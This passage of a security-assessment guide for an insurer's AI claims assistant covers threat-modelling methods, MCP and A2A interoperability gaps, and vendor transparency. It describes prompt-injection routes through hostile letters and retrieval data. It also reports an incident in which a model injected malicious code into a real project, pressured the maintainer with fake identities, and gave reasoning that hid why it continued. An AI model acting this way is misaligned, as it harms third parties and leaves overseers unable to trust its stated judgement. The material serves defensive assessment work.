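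Doshi and colleagues used this hazard to derive a requirement that emails must not contain private information without the user's permission. They turned it into a rule that software outside the agent could enforce on every tool call. Such rules can block an action, require it, allow it automatically or make it depend on the user's confirmation. An automated search of a formal model of the system quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The search covered only runs up to a set length, and the guarantee depends on private information being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a working agent.

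STPA-Sec is less useful for finding technical bugs, such as the failure of Copilot's link filter to catch a web address written in an unusual way. A diagram of commands can also hide routes that only carry data. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, which concerns software updates for vehicles, bases the analysis on data flows instead.

### What threat catalogues add

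An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to discover it by thinking about "elevation of privilege". Catalogues of known attacks supply this knowledge. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. NIST's AI 100-2, the taxonomy behind the four classes of attack described earlier, gives more precise definitions.

OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, comes closest to describing problems between components. It adds dangers such as insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to another.

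The catalogues have different gaps. Huwyler notes that ATLAS concentrates on malicious attacks and largely leaves out other failures, such as a model becoming less accurate as the world changes. The OWASP list covers only language models. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, was designed with human attackers in mind, and Jackson and colleagues argue that it cannot account for AI systems that carry out attacks.

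An assessor who works through a catalogue one entry at a time can also miss attacks that combine vulnerabilities. The insurer might tick off prompt injection because it has a screening model, and excessive agency because a handler approves every payment. But a letter that gets past the screening model can still produce a misleading summary that leads the handler to approve a false payment. For each entry, the assessor should ask where the attack could enter and which connections it could reach next.

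The insurer also shouldn't copy severity scores from a catalogue or another company's assessment. In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), the severity score for an attack that wastes a model's computing time rose when the analysis moved to a system where the attacker needed no special access.

### How well the methods work on AI systems

Few studies compare these methods on AI systems. One of the most relevant, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), tested three methods designed for AI on a company's real system. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports, so it resembles the claims assistant. It has ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows.

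The researchers compared each method's findings with OWASP's ten categories for language-model applications, one of which did not apply. AIaaS, a method based on STRIDE, found threats in three categories. ADMIn, which covers attacks on data, models and inputs, and ThreatFinderAI, which uses software to help build attack graphs, each found threats in four, the extra one being prompt injection.

None of the methods found threats in the other five categories: supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leaks, and misinformation. Several of these concern what happens between components, such as where the model's output goes and what it can do there.

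The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which categories. Methods also get no credit for finding dangerous combinations that OWASP's list omits. Seven of the company's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest, but they had only read a report on the methods, not used them.

Tsafac Nkombong (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, reported that an assessment of a chatbot cut the success rate of attacks from 80 to 15 per cent. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case in a test environment and does not show whether another method would have done as well. None of these studies compared STRIDE applied connection by connection, attack graphs and STPA-Sec on the same AI system, so the argument for combining the three methods is based mainly on what each is designed to find.

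*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code and writes attack trees with suggested controls. In tests on seven applications, one of which used generative AI, the system listed an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application.

A panel of language models, with review by human experts, gave *ThreatForest*'s threats, attack trees and controls average scores of 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1. But only 29 per cent of its links between attack steps and catalogue entries were defensible, compared with 63 per cent for a single request to the same underlying model. The single request also matched or beat *ThreatForest* on the quality of individual items, though its coverage was narrower. The scores measure the quality of what the system wrote, not how many threats it missed.

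Two studies of 5G networks tested whether language models could sort threats into the STRIDE categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reported a best accuracy of 72 per cent, using models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models and found that larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to be reliable. Finding unknown threats is a different task from sorting known ones, so these results don't show how well models would do it.

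Language models may be more useful for making sure that an analyst asks every question. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions, which people then reviewed.

This kind of tool is itself an AI system with connections that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a system description altered to steer the analysis. If the insurer gives its design documents to such a tool, it should check the source of those documents and have a person compare the results with the diagram.

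### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on how large the system is, how much it can do without a person's approval, and how much time the assessor has.

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| A small system that only drafts text, with half a day available | STRIDE for connections that cross a trust boundary, then the OWASP list |
| Many components, suppliers or ways in | An attack graph, with software to draft it and a person to check it |
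| An agent that can pay, write to outsiders or delete data | STPA-Sec for the actions that are hardest to undo |
| Several agents that share memory or pass on tasks | STPA-Sec for their commands, then an attack graph that includes the shared memory |

Half a day is a realistic time for drawing the diagram of a small system and applying STRIDE by connection. The student teams in Tuma and Scandariato's experiment took about four hours. For a larger system, the assessor may have to set priorities before listing every threat. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, used two industrial case studies to compare STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts the most serious risks first. Participants found the same number of threats in the same time with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

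The claims assistant is small enough for the insurer to use all three methods in a few days. The insurer could start with STPA-Sec for payments and outgoing letters, because these can do the most damage. STRIDE would then help find weaknesses in the connections that lead to them, and an attack graph would show where controls could block several paths at once.

The insurer should reconsider its choice whenever the assistant gains more freedom to act. For example, if managers stop requiring approval for payments under €500, one of the main controls in the analysis disappears for those claims, even though every component and connection is still in place.

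## Assessing interoperability gaps

An arrow in a data-flow diagram shows that two components exchange data, but not whether they handle it compatibly. Components from different makers can be incompatible in three ways. In a format mismatch, they parse the same message into different contents. In a mismatch of meaning, they parse the same contents but interpret them differently. In a mismatch of security assumptions, they interpret the contents the same way, but each relies on a protection that the other does not provide.

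### Format

A payment request in the claims assistant might contain the field "amount" twice, first with €90 and then with €9,000. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. If the tool server checks €90 against the insurer's payment limit but the payment system reads €9,000, a fraudster can get past the limit without breaking into any system.

The same thing can happen when one program reads a message's header and another reads its body. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Since its July 2026 version, a gateway can direct traffic by reading a header instead of inspecting the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The body also states what the sender wants. Suppose a gateway lets any program list the tools but only the orchestrator use them. An attacker could send a request with "list" in the header and a payment proposal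 in the body. The insurer should test that its tool server rejects requests whose header and body don't match.

Missing version numbers cause a more ordinary problem. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for connecting agents to one another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an A2A request without a version number counts as version 0.3, not the latest version. An agent that supports only version 1.0 then returns an error. This is a risk to availability, but the error makes the failure visible.

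### Meaning

A claim file might include an injured passenger's medical report, which the customer database marks "restricted" because only the passenger may receive it. The tool server converts the file to plain text for the model and loses the mark, because the plain text has no field for it. The model then quotes the diagnosis in a letter to the policyholder. Keeping the word "restricted" would not prevent this if the maker of the letter tool used it for documents that only certain staff may edit.

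AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A has no field for the operation that a caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. If the claims assistant asks a garage's agent to "sort out the repair for claim 4417", the agent might send a quote or book the work. The request doesn't specify which, so a rule that allows quotes but forbids bookings has no stated operation to check.

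AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The receiver would use the declaration only to restrict what the caller may do; otherwise, a caller could gain permissions just by claiming them. AGNTCY promotes its own identity service for agents, but anyone can check the specification to confirm that the field is missing.

### Security assumptions

The maker of a tool server may expect customers to run it on a private network, behind a gateway that checks who is calling. The maker of the orchestrator may expect the tool server to check callers itself. If the insurer connects the two without a gateway, any program that can reach the server can use its tools.

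In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a company had put a server for its customer database on the public internet, although it meant the server for internal use. The server had no authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

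One side of an exchange may assume that an optional protection is working when the other side has not enabled it. In A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. AG2's *Card Signing* describes software in which the publisher can sign the card and the client can check the signature, but each is a separate option. A publisher may therefore sign every card and believe that clients are safe from forgeries even if none of them check the signatures.

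Replacing a model can also break an assumption that other components depend on. For example, a filter that searches outgoing letters for customer records might rely on the old model writing "Policy no." before each number. If the new model puts the number in the middle of a sentence without that label, the filter misses it. A supplier can cause the same failure by updating a model without telling anyone.

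If the filter is a language model, replacing it with another model can greatly change its error rate. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) gave nine models the same instructions for spotting manipulated Agent Cards. On 260 invented attacks, the best model, GPT-5.5, caught 92.3 per cent and the worst, Mistral Nemo, caught 25.8 per cent.

False alarms varied just as much. Among 310 real cards, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 that human reviewers distrusted but also flagged 45.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 82.1 per cent of the distrusted cards and flagged only 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but an insurer that replaces its screening model and keeps the old instructions can't assume the old test results still apply.

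### What MCP and A2A specify

The insurer's tool server could use MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024. If the insurer wanted its assistant to communicate with a garage's agent, the two could use A2A, which Google released in April 2025. The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. The current version of A2A is 1.0, which came out in March 2026 and had a minor update in May.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Servers that offer it over the web should use OAuth, an established standard in which an authorisation server gives a program an access token to show with each request. A protected server must accept only access tokens meant for it and must not pass on any others, which removes one cause of the confused deputy problem. The July version also ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued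 them. The Agentic AI Foundation expects this and related changes to reduce the chance that one organisation's system will accept a permission meant for another's.

The vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that A2A keeps the caller's identity out of the message and relies on ordinary web methods such as OAuth. An agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, and the request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. But A2A does not define what the permission covers. The working draft of the next version states this and adds that agents must not assume an approval extends to later messages in the same task.

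| Question | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Do callers have to prove who they are? | Only if the operator turns authorisation on | The server must check permission for every operation, but listing a login method on the card is optional |
| Does the request name the operation? | Yes, it names the tool | No |
| Who decides what a caller may do? | The operator, who can require particular permissions | The operator |
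| When does a permission end? | The authorisation server decides, and its workings are outside the specification | Not defined |

Neither protocol specifies whether the insurer's assistant may open a particular customer's file, which is reasonable because a general standard cannot contain every company's rules. Knowing that the assistant uses MCP therefore doesn't establish what it is permitted to do. Standards writers are working on some of the gaps. A July 2026 draft from the internet standards body IETF (2026) builds authentication for agents from existing standards and is meant to identify what those standards lack.

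### Measurements of deployed servers

Several earlier studies examined the code or registry entries of MCP servers, in samples of 1,899 to 67,057 servers, without contacting live ones. Two studies published in 2026 tested live servers on the public internet. The larger was by Zhou and colleagues. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested fewer servers but also called their tools. For A2A, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million domains for Agent Cards.

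| Study | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live MCP servers | 40.6% had no authentication, 29.0% used a fixed key and 30.5% used OAuth |
| Zhou and colleagues | 119 MCP servers with OAuth | Every server had at least one flaw; 325 flaws in total |
| Padilla | 414 MCP servers | 91.8% had no OAuth; 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | 310 valid Agent Cards | 27 suspicious, 1 malicious |

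A server without OAuth may still require a key, so the figure of 91.8 per cent is not the share of servers open to anyone. It is also probably too high for MCP servers in general, because Padilla left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70 per cent. Padilla counted the servers that let anyone use their tools without credentials in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464, or 23 per cent.

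Many of the open servers matter little. In a random sample of servers without authentication, Zhou and colleagues found that most were tests or demonstrations. Padilla found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, which also suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

The 119 servers are not typical either. The researchers chose servers that let new client programs register themselves automatically, and they had to drop 316 others because of strict company access controls, so the sample probably excludes the better-defended servers.

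The one malicious card contained a message to other agents that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation". Reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so an agent with an honest-looking card could still behave badly. None of these studies covers servers inside company networks, where the insurer's tool server would normally be. An assessor can use the studies as a list of mistakes to look for, but not to estimate how likely the insurer is to have made them.

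### Are common protocols safer?

A common protocol reduces the number of connectors that engineers have to design from scratch. If an insurer has four AI systems that each need the same ten tools, it would need 4 × 10 = 40 separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each system and each tool needs only one, for a total of 4 + 10 = 14. Engineers can examine 14 connectors more carefully than 40, and a correction to the specification can benefit everyone who adopts it. The insurer can also replace a tool's supplier without rewriting the orchestrator, so it depends less on any single company.

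A standard interface also helps attackers. An MCP server provides a machine-readable list of its tools, with descriptions, and if the server lacks authentication, anyone who can connect to it can read that list. Attackers can find such servers through the same search engines the researchers used.

A flaw in a common protocol can also spread widely. MCP's March 2025 specification recommended that authorisation servers let new clients register automatically. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers selected for having this feature and found flaws in it on 96.6 per cent of them. In their wider sample of 2,428 OAuth servers, 46 per cent advertised the feature. The July 2026 version of MCP discourages automatic registration but keeps it for compatibility, so the flaws may persist for years.

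None of these researchers tested improvised connections, so the high failure rates do not show that improvised connections are safer. Such connections may just be harder to find and study. MCP is the better choice for the insurer as long as the tool server stays off the public internet and makes its own decisions about customers and payments. An improvised connection would need the same two precautions, and the insurer's engineers would have to discover every other problem themselves.

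### Lock-in as a risk to availability

Despite ENISA's doubts, dependence on a single supplier belongs in the assessment at least when it prevents the insurer from restoring a service.

ANSSI described a different kind of lock-in, in which people can no longer do the AI system's work if it fails. The agency expects this to develop over years of heavy use and considers it most serious where critical processes are highly automated. A common protocol does not protect against it, because a second supplier's model does not help when both models are unavailable or the insurer's own orchestrator fails.

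The insurer can estimate the damage with simple arithmetic. Suppose 600 claims arrive each day and the staff can handle 150 without the assistant. The backlog then grows by 450 a day and reaches 2,250 after five days. If the restored assistant can process 750 claims a day, it needs another 15 days to catch up. The number of claims staff can handle without the assistant will fall as experienced handlers leave, so the insurer should measure it again each year.

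ANSSI recommends planning a way to operate without AI. It also advises organisations to ask whether their contracts let them retrieve their data from a supplier, and whether they could do so in the time available. For example, a right to retrieve ten years of claims helps little during an outage if the transfer takes a month.

### Records that do not match between organisations

Incompatible records can hide a risk from an insurer even when its search software works well. If a supplier sends its AI bill of materials in one of the two main formats and the insurer's software reads only the other, someone has to convert it. The conversion might drop the field that contains the version of a vulnerable library. The insurer's search would then return no results, just as it would if the system didn't contain that version.

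Vulnerability identifiers have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine numbers from CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, while Padilla filed 68 advisories in GitHub's separate system. A company that searches only by CVE number could miss advisories that don't have one. Padilla's comparison of earlier research lists no disclosures for Zhou and colleagues, despite their nine CVE numbers, and an insurer could miss them too.

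Some failures have no identifier. Huwyler notes that CVE databases do not track how often models invent facts or produce biased results. He also says that security teams and lawyers use different language, with security teams talking about attacks on models and lawyers about duties and liability. At the insurer, the security team might record "indirect prompt injection" while the legal team records "unlawful disclosure of health data", and neither would realise that both entries concern the same hostile letter.

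ENISA's advisory group has called for common terms across the EU and for risk management tools that work together. Its paper *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) also suggests a grid of the cybersecurity requirements common to several EU laws. The paper is advice and does not bind the agency. Common terms would help, but a single official list could also spread its omissions to everyone. ENISA's early lists left out prompt injection, and making them the standard would have spread that gap. Until better tools exist, the insurer can keep a short table that matches each supplier's terms and identifiers to its own.

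### A contract table for each connection

The assessor can look for all three kinds of mismatch by writing each connection's contract as a table, with one column for what the sender does and another for what the receiver relies on. The two columns should be filled in from separate evidence, such as each maker's documentation and a sample of real messages, because an engineer who knows both components tends to fill in from memory an agreement that the components themselves lack.

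This is the table for the link between the orchestrator and the tool server.

| Level and item | Orchestrator | Tool server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: version | States the July 2026 version of MCP in every request | Also accepts older versions | Gap: turn off the older versions |
| Format: repeated fields | Passes on any field that the model repeats | Checks the first value and forwards both | Gap: reject requests with repeated fields |
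| Meaning: amounts | Copies "1.250" from the invoice | Reads the point as a decimal point | Gap: send 125000 cents and the currency |
| Meaning: retries | Resends a payment proposal after 30 seconds without a reply | Treats every proposal as new | Gap: number each proposal and ignore repeats |
| Meaning: confidentiality | Treats all returned text alike | Drops the "restricted" mark | Gap: return the mark in its own field and check it before sending letters |
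| Security: caller | Presents the assistant's key | Checks that the key is valid for this server | Match |
| Security: customer | Passes on whatever policy number the model supplies | Relies on the orchestrator to have checked it | Gap: issue a key that covers only the claimant |
| Security: payments | Relies on a person to approve each one | Sends proposals to the payment system, which waits for a handler | Match |
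| Security: letters | Relies on the tool server to stop unsuitable ones | Sends every letter it receives | Gap: hold letters that contain restricted material |

MCP's specification helps with only the version and the caller, so the insurer has to settle the other seven items itself. The retry problem could cost money even without an attack, because one slow reply would result in claims handlers receiving two identical proposals.

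### Conformance tests and a replacement exercise

A conformance test checks whether a component follows a specification. The insurer should run the available tests for MCP and then write its own for every row of the contract table, since a server can follow MCP exactly and still open the wrong customer's file. In the most useful tests, engineers send bad messages, such as a request with no key, a key for a different server, two amounts, or a header that contradicts the message. The tool server should refuse each one and record the refusal.

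An assessment should also test how software compares web addresses. When an MCP client checks which authorisation server has replied, it must compare the two addresses exactly, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a difference. For the address of the MCP server itself, the specification recommends accepting capital letters in the server's name. A programmer who uses the same comparison routine for both will break one of the rules.

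The contract table records only the assumptions that somebody thought of. To find others, the insurer can replace one component in a test copy of the system:

1. Choose a component that the insurer might really have to replace, such as the language model, and save the results of a fixed set of honest and hostile claims.
2. Install the alternative without changing anything else, and run the same claims again.
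3. Record every difference, including attacks that a filter used to catch and honest claims that it now blocks.
4. Repair the connections, add the newly discovered assumptions to the contract table, and note how long the work took.

Moving to a new version of a protocol can serve as an exercise in assessing interoperability gaps. The Agentic AI Foundation expects most MCP servers that only look things up to need modest changes for the July 2026 version, and those that depend on sessions to need a wider review. Under the old design, a client received a session ID at the start and repeated it in every later request (Dash, *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, 2026). The new version has no sessions. A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a reference, which the client returns as an ordinary input to the tool (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

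This change could create a vulnerability in the claims assistant. If the tool server used the session to track which customer's claim was in progress, the model might now supply the claim reference along with the other inputs, and a hostile letter could try to make it supply a different one. The tool server must therefore check that the reference belongs to the claim for which the insurer issued the key. Conformance tests might not reveal the problem, because the old and new versions could each pass their own.

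Once a year, the insurer should also switch off the test copy's model and have claims handlers work through a morning's claims by hand. The number they finish is the best available figure for the backlog calculation, and the time engineers needed to install a different model is a realistic estimate of how long the outage would last.

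## Assessing loss of transparency

When a supplier changes a model without telling anyone, the insurer loses transparency as well as compatibility. Loss of transparency can mean that the insurer does not know why the language model gave an answer, what the supplier has done to the model, or what the assistant did with a particular claim. Each of these three problems needs its own test.

| What the insurer cannot see | Example | Test |
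|---|---|---|
| The model's internal workings | The model recommends refusing a claim, and its stated reason may not be the real one | Change the fact that the model called decisive and see whether the recommendation changes |
| What the supplier knows | The vendor replaces a safety filter without telling customers | Ask for specific facts, and check regularly whether the model's behaviour has changed |
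| What the running system did | The log shows a false payment but not the letter that caused it | Reconstruct an incident from the records alone and time it |

Not understanding the model's internal workings is, strictly speaking, a problem of interpretability, but it hinders an investigator just as much. The problems can occur separately. For example, an insurer whose vendor is very open can still delete its own logs after a week.

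### Can the insurer rely on the model's explanations?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, models trained to reason in this way mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction in an invoice works much like a hint, so the model could obey it and still give a plausible reason for paying.

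More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. For example, a model that can't do a long calculation without writing out the steps has to use what it writes. But a model may not need written reasoning to recommend that the insurer refuse a claim, and the same paper cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that faithfulness also varies with the model and the task, so the insurer can't assume that a good result for one model applies to its replacement.

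*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four ways to check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rephrasing it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If a serious mistake in the reasoning does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. Most of these checks require editing the reasoning, which the vendor of a rented model may not allow.

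*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes how the insurer can instead change the facts of the claim. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a claim because the repair took place after the policy expired. An engineer changes only the repair date, to one before the policy expired, and runs the claim 20 times because the model's answers vary. If the assistant still recommends refusal nearly every time, the date was not decisive. The engineer should also change something the explanation left out, such as the customer's name or a line of small print on the invoice. If that changes the recommendation, the explanation omitted a cause.

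A fraudster may also influence the explanation, as the EchoLeak email could by including an instruction to Copilot not to cite that email. The claims handler therefore still needs to see the original documents.

### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

A model's answers about what it would do can also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found an example after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. It had asked several models to break into a simulated network, with internet access turned on and safeguards against hacking turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)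 reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) examined how the model's own failings had contributed to the incident. The full study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tool results and no internet connection, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

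With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said the attack would be harmful and was outside the test. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though, when asked separately, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

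The models' reasoning during the attacks was not a reliable warning either. Real-world harm came up in the reasoning in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5's reasoning also included bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found in any of the models supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

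These experiments used hacking exercises with safeguards off, so they do not show how often a claims assistant would act against its own stated judgement. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledged that the reasoning and the answers both came from the models under investigation, and that it is unclear how anyone could verify them. They still considered the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident.

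The insurer should therefore keep whatever reasoning its vendor provides and use it to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't treat a good answer as evidence of safety. If an engineer asks the assistant whether it would send one customer's medical report to another, it will probably say no. The engineer learns more by sending a hostile letter to a test copy of the system.

### What suppliers disclose

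Only the vendor can tell the insurer what data it used to train the model, which safeguards it applies and how well they work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the most opaque subjects.

The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously published. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. Buyers can therefore favor more open vendors.

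Many of the 100 indicators, such as water use, have little to do with security. The insurer could turn the most relevant ones into questions for its vendor:

- What kinds of data did you use to train the model, and where did they come from?
- Which safeguards does the model have, and how did you measure their effect?
- How do you number versions, and where do you list changes?
- How do you report security incidents?
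- How long do you keep the claims that we send?

For each question, the insurer should record the date and whether the vendor answered publicly, in confidence or not at all. A confidential answer can be just as useful for the assessment as a public one, but the insurer can't compare it with what other customers have learned.

### Silent updates

An answer can also go out of date without the insurer knowing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change that significantly alters how a deployed system behaves for its users. The vendor can make such a change without retraining the model, for example by changing the system prompt or a safety filter, or by sending some requests to a different model. Even if the change is an improvement, such as a fix for a new attack, the insurer's old test results may no longer apply.

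Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models:

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes measurements of safety | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

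A general model name can be convenient, but it can also hide a change of version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving customers through several versions of the model. It recorded upgrades in its changelog, but a customer who logged only the name would not know which version had handled a claim.

The study used public documents and ordinary access, so a large customer may be able to get better information through its contract. The insurer should also use its contract to get explicit permission to test the model, because six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage outside evaluation in other ways.

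Silent changes can also be attacks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Testing for a silent update

Chauvin and colleagues also developed a cheap way to detect changes. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the reply. The researchers send the model a single letter, "x", ask for one token and record these log probabilities. They repeat this several times and compare the averages with those from an earlier period:

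S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier period, and bᵢ is the average in the later one. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 last week and −0.35, −1.80 and −3.50 this week. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0, so S = 0.15.

The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the insurer needs to know whether 0.15 is unusual. It can pool the readings from both weeks, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives 0.15 or more. If fewer than 1 per cent of the splits do, something has probably changed. A daily test with this threshold would still raise about four false alarms a year (365 × 0.01), so the insurer should repeat the test before acting on a positive result.

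The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It scored 0.915 for telling altered models from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test based on algebra questions scored 0.878, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the new method's clearest advantage is its lower cost. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14, versus $332 for the algebra test.

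Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Many of the services were hosts running other companies' open models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a vendor changes its own closed model. Their test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software running it.

Many vendors do not return log probabilities. In the same study, only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore looks for changes using only the access an ordinary customer has.

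The insurer can also rerun a fixed set of honest and hostile claims every week. This costs more, but it shows whether a change affects the claims assistant. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new version until it meets set standards for safety and performance. A gate works well if the insurer can stay on the old version while it tests the new one. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the insurer is already using the changed model when the tests run, and can only restrict the assistant or switch it off.

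*Test Before You Deploy* cites an example from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent in three months, although the version name stayed the same. A change in how a model presents code can stop it from running directly, so the drop does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Such a change can still break a connected program, just as new wording in the insurer's letters could make a filter that looks for "Policy no." fail.

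### Does transparency help attackers?

Vendors can reasonably object that information useful to a customer may also help an attacker. For example, log probabilities can reveal a silent update, but Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used them to work out proprietary details of a model, including one of its layers, and other research that used them to recover a prompt. Explanations can also help an attacker. If the insurer tells a fraudster that it refused a claim because the invoice number did not match the garage's usual format, the fraudster can correct the format on the next invoice.

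This is a good argument for withholding some details, but not for general secrecy. The version name and date of a change would help an attacker very little, and the insurer needs both. The insurer can also tell a refused customer which policy term and facts led to the decision without revealing how its fraud checks work.

The vendor can show more sensitive material only to assessors. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. They also arranged an independent review by METR. For the separate incidents in its own tests, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks, which the two could extend by agreement.

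Limited disclosure requires everyone else to trust the few people with access. The company under review may choose the reviewers and influence how long they have. An insurer that relies on a confidential review should ask who carried it out, which version they examined, what they were not allowed to see and whether they could publish criticism without the company's approval.

### Reconstructing an incident from the records

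The best test of the insurer's own records is to have someone investigate an incident with nothing else to go on. The insurer can use a past incident or stage one in a test copy of the claims assistant:

1. An engineer hides an instruction in an old customer letter and puts it in the retrieval index. When the assistant later handles an honest customer's claim, the instruction makes it propose a payment to the wrong account.
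2. An investigator who did not help to stage the incident receives only a complaint that the customer's money never arrived.
3. The investigator tries to find the cause from the records, without asking the engineers who built the system.
4. A colleague notes how long each answer takes and then compares the answers with what really happened.

The results of a first exercise might look like this.

| Question | Time to answer | Reason for the result |
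|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant do? | 10 minutes | The tool server logs every action |
| What text did the model receive? | 15 minutes | The orchestrator logs every prompt |
| Which document contained the instruction? | 3 days | The log does not name the source of each passage, so the investigator has to search the index by hand |
| Which version of the model was in use? | Not answered | The log contains only a general name |
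| What did the claims handler see and approve? | 40 minutes | The summary and the approval are in separate logs |
| Which other claims did the letter affect? | 1 day | The investigator has to search every prompt since the letter arrived |

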